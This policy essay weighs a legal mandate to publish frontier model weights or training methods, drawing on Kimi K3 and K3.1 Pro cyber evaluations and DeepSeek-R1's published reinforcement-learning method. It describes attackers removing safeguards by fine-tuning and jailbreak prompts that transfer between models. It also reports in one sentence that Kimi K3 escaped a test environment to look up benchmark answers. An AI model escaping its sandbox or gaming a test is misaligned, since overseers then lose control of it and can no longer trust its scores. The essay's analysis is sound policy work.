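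With ordinary software, publishing the code tends to help defenders, who find a bug, fix it and send out an update. Seger and colleagues argued that publishing very capable models would favour attackers more, partly because attackers can remove safeguards and ignore updates. Defenders also need a lot of time and money to find a model's flaws, and often have no simple fix. An open model can also put closed ones at risk. Researchers used open models to develop a way around safeguards, and found that it also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

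They thought society could get many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and more public say over how companies develop AI. They admitted that these alternatives also have shortcomings. They also wrote that a model might become safe to open-source later, as defences improve. Their view is compatible with a mandate that applies some years after a model's launch, but not at launch.

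Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that almost nobody had measured the marginal risk. They said an analysis should cover the threat, the existing risk and defences without open models, evidence of the risk open models add, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and the assumptions made. They checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. Open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet, and two studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.

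They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. They also said that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong. Their framework is limited for assessing existential risk because it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and they explicitly left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

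The US government took a position between the two. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to say that restrictions would never be appropriate. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

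NTIA's *Recommendations* include measuring what it calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. During those months, officials can study the closed model to see what open models will soon be able to do, and decide whether to strengthen defences or restrict release. The agency noted that restrictions work best before an open model has the ability, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove. A mandate to release frontier models at launch would eliminate the runway.

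Kapoor and colleagues make a good argument against banning open models, but it gives little support to a mandate. If nobody knows how much risk a release adds, a developer can reasonably decide to release its own model after testing it. It's much harder to justify a law that makes every developer release its models despite that uncertainty.

### What has changed since 2024

Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI had arguably not yet reached the level needed for the most extreme harms. Developers are now less sure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 thesis, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The thesis also reports that Anthropic later withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the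 model's hacking abilities. A strict mandate would have required Anthropic to publish both models.

Open models have become stronger too, and by January 2026 some of them matched or beat the leading closed models on certain tests of reasoning and web research. This lowers marginal risk because each new open model adds less to what is already public, but it also raises marginal risk because the public models are now closer to being able to cause serious harm.

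The evidence has improved, but more slowly than the models have. OpenAI's study seriously tried to measure what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, at least for one model. But its tests measure a model's skill, and nobody knows how many more attacks a given level of skill would lead to. The thresholds NTIA wanted still do not exist. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that governments recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Tse and colleagues advise open-weight developers to set their own warning levels lower than closed developers do.

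### Whether safeguards could survive release

A release mandate would be much safer if developers could give the weights safeguards that attackers could not remove. Casper and colleagues, including both Seger and Bommasani, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models.

The most promising approach is still to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The best-known study of this is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and others. Describing its results and those of later work, Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and that the filtered models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

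OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but this made little difference to the model's ability in biology. The company removed hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount, after training both to stop refusing. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it didn't. Casper and colleagues take this to mean that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Nobody yet knows how well filtering can work where dangerous and useful knowledge are almost the same, as in hacking and cyber defence. Moonshot has since removed cyber data from the training of one of its Kimi models.

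Casper and colleagues report that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. An attacker could supply such documents or connect the model to the web. It is still unknown how much the gaps in a model's knowledge would limit it on a long, realistic project.

Filtering also has a drawback that a mandate would make worse. A company that sells a closed model to drug developers wants it to contain a lot of biological knowledge. If the law made the company publish every frontier model, it would have to choose between removing that knowledge for all its customers and giving it to everyone. Modular training, which aims to collect dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network, might avoid this choice. The developer could remove that part from the public version and keep it for approved users, and a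 law could require publication of only the public version. This would work only if the knowledge stayed in its own part and restoring it were as hard for an attacker as adding it to a model trained without it. Casper and colleagues also ask whether models can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data, which would weaken both modular training and filtering.

Protection added after the main training is much weaker. Developers can train a model to refuse requests or try to make it unlearn a subject, but Casper and colleagues found that attackers have repeatedly undone this within dozens of steps of fine-tuning. Independent testers needed only several hundred steps to break the best methods. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, but this does not yet work reliably. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and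 cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be finding the right training data, but nobody knows how hard that is.

Other techniques would let a developer release a model gradually. For example, the developer could keep some layers of the network on its own servers or lock the model to approved hardware. But these protections end when the developer publishes the full weights. Watermarks in the weights can help people trace copies of a model, but they don't stop anyone from using it.

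So no existing safeguard would make an otherwise dangerous model safe to publish. A mandate could instead exempt any model that failed a test like OpenAI's, which would remove much of the danger. But while OpenAI had a reason to find gpt-oss safe because it wanted to release the model, a company that wanted to protect its secrets under a mandate would have a reason to find its model dangerous. If the thresholds were unpublished, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was right. A regulator would have to set the thresholds itself and have independent experts run the tests.

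## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: near-frontier weights in public hands

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and it published the weights eleven days later. In October it launched a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, and published those weights in November. Both releases were voluntary, like OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, but the Kimi models are far more capable than gpt-oss, and government testers have measured how well they can hack. The test results give a good idea of how much near-frontier ability is already public, and how much more a mandate would add.

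### A test four days before the release

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. A model that size is far too large to run on a home computer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together while only Moonshot had the weights. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, scored 24%, while the top US models averaged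 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The last and most serious stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The top models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top US models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. The testers also switched off the US models'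 safeguards, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what ordinary customers could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with the testers' hacking tasks, and neither did K3.1 Pro's when it was tested later.

Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July (Forkast) and published a technical report with them (The Decoder). *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, in *Data Points*, noted that the licence was restrictive. A licence can stop law-abiding companies from selling access to a model, but criminals will ignore it.

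Irregular then ran the model on its own hardware. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in one of Irregular's sets of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, could do so. Kimi K3 solved nothing in a harder set, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software. Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Closed models have also escaped from test environments.

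### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with extensive further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Its hacking ability rose steadily during this training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security problems among the model's practice tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

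Moonshot also trained a version without the removal for comparison. Each version had three attempts at turning recently disclosed flaws, in software such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81.0%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain from the extra training.

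That sixth may have mattered more than it seems, because it put the released K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which Constantin reports scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score and set a new high for public weights. By this measure, the removal kept the marginal risk of the release low. But 81% is still a high rate of working attacks, and Moonshot designed and ran the test itself.

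### How K3.1 Pro compared with Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December, about a month after the weights were released, AISI published an outside evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June and restricts it to selected users. AISI used three new simulated networks with better defences than its earlier ones. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

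The easiest network had antivirus software on every machine and took 23 steps to overcome. K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Each model also tried 12 times to break into the hardest network, Zero Energy, which has no deliberate weakness, and failed every time. These are too few attempts to show which model is better. A successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42.

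After the removal, K3.1 Pro was still about as good at attacking networks as the best closed models of June. AISI didn't test an unfiltered version for comparison, so its results can't show how much the removal achieved. The remaining ability is not very surprising, because breaking into a network takes planning, persistence and a lot of debugging, and Moonshot had deliberately kept the training that teaches those skills. The removal also came after Kimi K3, the model K3.1 Pro was built on, had finished pre-training, so anything K3 had learned about security by then remained. Filtering from the start has worked better, at least in biology. A law that relied on developers to filter their data before a compulsory release would depend on a method that has so far removed only a little of models' hacking ability.

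### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from about three months to about seven. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated gaps of 93 days for K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

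| Estimate | What it measured | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| AISI, July | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December | General ability | K3.1 Pro | 3 |
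| AISI, December | Attacks on new simulated networks | K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 |

Part of the difference is timing. Epoch AI published its October figure a week before K3.1 Pro appeared, and a single strong release can shrink the gap by months. Another part is which skill is measured. Kimi K3 did nearly as well as the leaders on general benchmarks but much worse at hacking. The Decoder suggests that it may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced hacking requests, so it would not have learned that skill from them. GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. CAISI found that it matched a US model from December 2025 in overall ability and a newer one, from February 2026, in hacking.

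Task length also matters, since GLM-5.2 kept up better on short exercises than on a long attack. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so one fixed set shouldn't be used to measure all models. An old test that every good model passes would show no gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of tasks models can complete and estimated a gap of about 4.4 months.

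All of these estimates start from the day a closed model becomes available to at least some customers. Companies also use some models only internally, so the lag behind the strongest existing model is longer than any of these estimates.

### How much preparation time a mandate would cost

The gap is the same window that NTIA calls the policymaking runway. AISI calls it a "preparation time", because defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses. A release mandate would put a second limit on that time. If L is the number of months by which open models trail and D is the delay that the law allows before a developer must publish, then:

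preparation time = the smaller of L and D

| Rule | Preparation time if open models trail by 4 months | If they trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 4 months | 7 months |
| Release at launch | 0 | 0 |
| Release after 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Release after 6 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| Release after 12 months | 4 months | 7 months |

Suppose a group of hospitals needs five months (an invented figure) to secure its systems against a new model. If open models trail closed ones by four months, the hospitals are currently exposed for one month. Requiring companies to release weights at launch would expose them for five months, and requiring release after three months would expose them for two. Requiring release after a year would leave the exposure at one month, because comparable open models would already be available.

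The same calculation applies to real models. K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5. If the law had required Anthropic to release Mythos 5's weights at launch, attackers could have downloaded that hacking ability in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since broken into Zero Energy. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. Under a law requiring release at launch, the Astra weights would already be public.

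The formula leaves out two effects, and both omissions make a mandate look safer than it would be. First, it assumes that open developers will keep catching up and publishing regardless of the law, but they may not. China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would ban exports of some AI hacking technology and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, and Moonshot has said there are abilities it would rather not release. If open developers stopped, a mandate with a twelve-month delay would become the main way for dangerous abilities to become public.

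A mandate could also shorten the lag, because published weights are a starting point for further training. Moonshot raised its model's score on its exploit test from 33% to 81% in just over three months. A well-funded group could attempt something similar with any frontier model that a law made public, though Moonshot used a lot of computing power and knew its model better than an outside group would. The original developer's safety tests would not cover the resulting model.

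However, the window helps only defenders who have access to the closed model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin. A hospital in France or Kenya that could not use it got no benefit from Mythos during those months beyond a warning. K3.1 Pro may be the first model of that strength that such defenders can use on their own systems.

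### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, the day after the test results for Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published an open letter supporting open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against a ban. It says attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. It also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, whereas open weights let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards.

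Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a company statement. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban and said one would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

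The two sides agree more than the publicity suggested. Neither wants to ban open models or legally require anyone to release one. They disagree mainly about whether to favor openness or restriction while the evidence is incomplete.

Both also stand to make money from their positions. Besides the chip and cloud companies, the letter's signatories include CrowdStrike, which sells cyber defence, and Meta and Mistral, which make open models themselves. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free model that is nearly as good puts pressure on its prices. Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and on industrial-scale distillation, which would hold back his cheapest competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, fear regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest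 companies from competition. Moonshot has a business reason too, since it can keep selling subscriptions and access to its models after giving the weights away, as a Brookings Institution researcher points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the government tests than to either statement.

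Amodei's proposal would need testing to finish early enough to influence a model's release. AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results four days before the weights came out, and AISI's comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 appeared a month too late to influence the release. The US government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models entirely, which MacCarthy (2026) criticizes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He wants the government to ban models that fail, and thinks it could enforce the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. A release mandate with a safety exception would need the same testing and enforcement, and the tests would also have to finish before the law's deadline for publication.

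### Does broad access help defenders more than attackers?

The letter's argument is strongest on cybersecurity. With an open model, a company can search its own code for flaws without showing that code to anyone. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models. Moonshot reasonably argues that old software, which security experts seldom look at, could finally get some attention. Once somebody has fixed a flaw, others can copy the fix for almost nothing.

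But attackers save the same money, and they often move faster than defenders. Firefox's developers put security fixes into the browser's public code before users receive the update. In a report listed by Epoch AI, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix can therefore help attackers until users install it. Many organisations take weeks or months to install updates, and some old equipment never receives them.

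The effect of public weights depends heavily on who lacks access today. Defenders who can already pay for a strong closed model gain privacy and a lower price. Criminals whom the closed developer would detect and cut off gain the whole ability, as do defenders whom companies or governments have shut out. Nobody has counted these groups, but large companies and software makers, whose fixes protect everyone else, mostly belong to the first group. If they get a new model some months before the public does, they can repair the most widely used software first, and the later release does less harm. Delaying the release of weights keeps some or all of this advantage, which release at launch gives up.

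Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses, so good basic security gives an organisation some protection against both. It gives less protection against the Astra models. Even a severe wave of hacking would not necessarily threaten humanity's survival, though simultaneous attacks on power, water and hospitals could kill a great many people.

Amodei's strongest point concerns biology, where defenders can't respond with a software update. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines. The first of those vaccines won approval within a year, faster than he suggests, but manufacturing them and vaccinating most of the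 world took much longer.

If defences take 24 months to build and open models trail the frontier by four, people are exposed for 20 months without a mandate and for 24 if a mandate requires release at launch. The extra four months could be terrible, but most of the exposure would exist anyway. A few months' warning also helps much less in biology than in cybersecurity. Whether anyone publishes weights with the dangerous ability at all matters more than the timing, and a mandate without a safety exception would do the most harm by forcing the release of weights that no one would otherwise have published.

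Amodei's fear may be premature. Someone who wants to make a weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and good advice from a model may not make up for lacking them. MacCarthy describes how a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to start a pandemic with poliovirus. The model answered, but that doesn't prove the answer would have worked. Open models also help scientists develop vaccines and tests, including scientists in countries that can't afford the best closed models.

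The evidence on biology is also thinner. The government tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro covered only hacking, and AISI warned against generalising from its results to other areas. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. If that is right, open models are close behind closed ones in the field where defence is slowest, and independent tests before release are more urgent for biology than for cybersecurity.

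### What Moonshot's choice can't show about a mandate

Moonshot released models that trailed the leading ones. Maier notes that, according to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. A mandate would apply to the leading models themselves, including the two that broke into Zero Energy. Moonshot also chose when to release its models and which data to remove.

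A US law requiring Anthropic or OpenAI to publish weights would also give the leading models to everyone, including the Chinese government. Moonshot's releases don't have the equivalent effect, because Moonshot is a Chinese company that trails US companies that already have better models. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will overtake the US and use AI for permanent military superiority or repression. Publishing the weights would not give such a state more chips, but it would erase the lead in models that US chip controls are supposed to protect. People who trust the US government less than he does might welcome that, since the same lead could let the US dominate others.

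K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only about a month when AISI reported on them, which is too short a time to learn whether attacks have increased. A first year without a clear rise in attacks would be mildly reassuring about models of this strength, but it would provide little evidence about stronger ones.

Voluntary release also provides only some of the research benefits that a mandate would. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers who have K3.1 Pro can already study the internals of a model that is three to five months behind the frontier. A mandate would let them do the same with the leading models and check what OpenAI and Anthropic say about those models, which they can't do by studying Kimi.

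## DeepSeek-R1: what followed when a training method was published

DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence about the effects of publishing training details than the Kimi releases, which mainly show what people can do with a model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025 with a paper explaining how it had taught the model to reason. OpenAI had announced a similar model, o1, four months earlier but revealed almost nothing about its training. Other researchers were using DeepSeek's method within weeks of its release, so the case gives some idea of what would happen if a law made leading companies publish their training methods.

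### How DeepSeek taught a model to reason

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained. They gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with one correct number and programming tasks that come with tests, but no worked solutions.

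The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0 (there was also a reward for laying the answer out properly, which the example below ignores). The training software then compared each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Comparing answers within a group also takes less computing than the older standard method,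 which needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an answer will earn.

After 10,400 rounds of this, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had also begun to write much longer answers, check its own work and try another approach when one failed, though nobody had taught it to. DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

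To make R1 itself, the researchers went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to solve many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. In a final round of reinforcement learning, they also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1.

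The computing for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. DeepSeek first gave that figure in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The base model had cost roughly another $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 leaves out earlier experiments on smaller models, so finding the method must have cost more. The figure is a better guide to what a rival would pay to repeat the work, because the rival could skip most of those experiments.

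### What DeepSeek and OpenAI kept to themselves

DeepSeek released R1's weights and the code for running it, but not its training code or its full training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues complained in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (May 2025) that many details needed to replicate the model were missing, including the settings for each stage. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, supplied many of the settings but promised only "data samples". A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum argued in *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* that R1 did not meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI because its training code and the information about its data were missing.

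OpenAI disclosed far less about o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company had used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" and that o1 improved with more training and more time to think, but it did not describe the problems, the rewards or the cost. OpenAI's December 2024 system card was similarly general. The company also hid o1's raw reasoning and showed customers a summary, partly for "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

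Even so, OpenAI's rivals learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that it was worth spending money to find out how.

### Who used the method, how soon and at what cost

Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, led one of the first attempts, called TinyZero. The team trained a model with 3 billion weights to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to search for solutions and check them in an experiment that cost about $30, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*. By April 2025, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had tried the method on other small models. Another team had found biases in DeepSeek's training procedure and reached 43.3% on the AIME with a 7-billion-weight model, according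 to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025).

Small experiments have since become even cheaper. The main run in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cost $5.44 in computing on a single rented chip. These cheap projects show that the method works and is easy to try, but none produced a model like R1.

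Reproducing R1 in full has proved much harder. In January 2025, Hugging Face launched a project to rebuild the missing data and code in three steps, copying first the smaller models derived from R1, then R1-Zero, and finally the whole process. In June 2026, a commenter on the forum thread *Open Reproduction of DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that the project seemed to have stopped after the first step. Keeping the data secret therefore slowed exact copying, but it hardly slowed the spread of the idea. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

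### Method, weights and distillation

Only part of what followed can be credited to DeepSeek's paper, because DeepSeek released the weights at the same time, and many of the best-known follow-up models were trained on R1's outputs. This method, called distillation, doesn't require knowing how the original model was trained. A team collects problems, generates solutions with R1, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes its own model on the rest.

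DeepSeek compared distillation with its published method by applying each to the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The first two rows of this table give the results, and the other rows come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | What it learned from | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test, 32 billion weights | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek's test, 32 billion weights | 800,000 examples, mostly solutions by R1 | 72.6% |
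| Light-R1, 32 billion weights | About 79,000 solutions by R1 | 73.0% |
| AM, 72 billion weights | 1.4 million examples with R1's reasoning | 76.5% |
| LIMO, 32 billion weights | 817 solutions by people and several models | 57.1% |

On this model, distillation beat the published method by more than 25 points and needed much less compute. A developer that wants a good small model quickly would therefore gain more from R1's outputs than from DeepSeek's paper. But distillation mainly helps developers behind the frontier, and none of these models matched R1's 79.8%. Guo and colleagues think further advances may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, so a company trying to advance the frontier would learn more from the paper.

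Press reports in January 2025 said researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed and which therefore could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So the method works without a reasoning model to copy, though this doesn't rule out that OpenAI's text helped R1.

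Releasing R1's weights let people run the model without DeepSeek's filters, a danger that publishing the paper alone would not have created. In the company's tests with prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filters and 4.3% of the time with them. By September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face.

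Releasing the weights also made distillation easier. R1 shows its full reasoning, and anyone with a copy can generate as many solutions to train other models on as their chips allow. Most of the distilled models would probably exist even if DeepSeek had released the model without the paper. If it had published only the paper, there would have been far fewer, but TinyZero and similar projects could still have gone ahead. A law requiring companies to publish training details would have effects more like those of the paper alone, unless it also required them to publish data that included their models' reasoning.

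### How a published method could raise catastrophic risk

A published method can help more developers build a dangerous model sooner, partly because they can skip experiments that have already failed. Guo and colleagues described two approaches that had not worked for them: rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, and searching through possible answers as game-playing programs search through moves. They also reported that reinforcement learning failed in their early attempts on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights and succeeded only on larger ones. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* team hoped that documenting such things would save others from "wasting time and compute on unproductive paths". This helps university researchers, but it would save the same time for a company racing to build more powerful AI.

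A published method can also reduce the computing others need to reach a given ability, which weakens any law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶. If someone then publishes a method that is three times as efficient, another developer can build an equally dangerous model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law will not apply.

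Such laws can also miss large gains in ability if they count only total computing. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning raised its AIME score by 62 percentage points but cost $202,000, about 3% of what the base model had cost.

The most serious worry, raised by Bostrom, is that a close race leaves the leader less time for safety work. The timing of o1 and R1 gives a rough idea of how much publication could shorten a lead. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it on maths about four months later. DeepSeek's two main training runs took under 12 days in total on 512 chips. If OpenAI had had to publish its method with the announcement, a well-equipped rival with a good base model might have caught up in a month or two, including time to prepare data and software. By this rough estimate, disclosure would have shortened OpenAI's four-month lead by two or three months.

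Training methods like this one can also greatly affect the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. It is unknown how much of the acceleration came from DeepSeek's publication, since OpenAI had already released its own reasoning model, o1.

### What efficiency gains do to the cost of a dangerous ability

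Researchers call the fall in computing needed for a given ability algorithmic progress. One way to measure it, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to find later models that match an earlier one while using less computing to train. If the computing needed falls by a factor of g each year and chip prices stay the same, then:

cost after t years = cost today ÷ gᵗ

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three similar estimates of g. Epoch AI found that the computing needed halves about every eight months, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold fall each year, and Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate concerns how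 quickly followers can match an ability someone else has already reached.

Here is what each estimate would do to the cost of an ability that takes $100 million of computing today:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8 times | $35 million | $12.5 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3 times | $33 million | $11 million |
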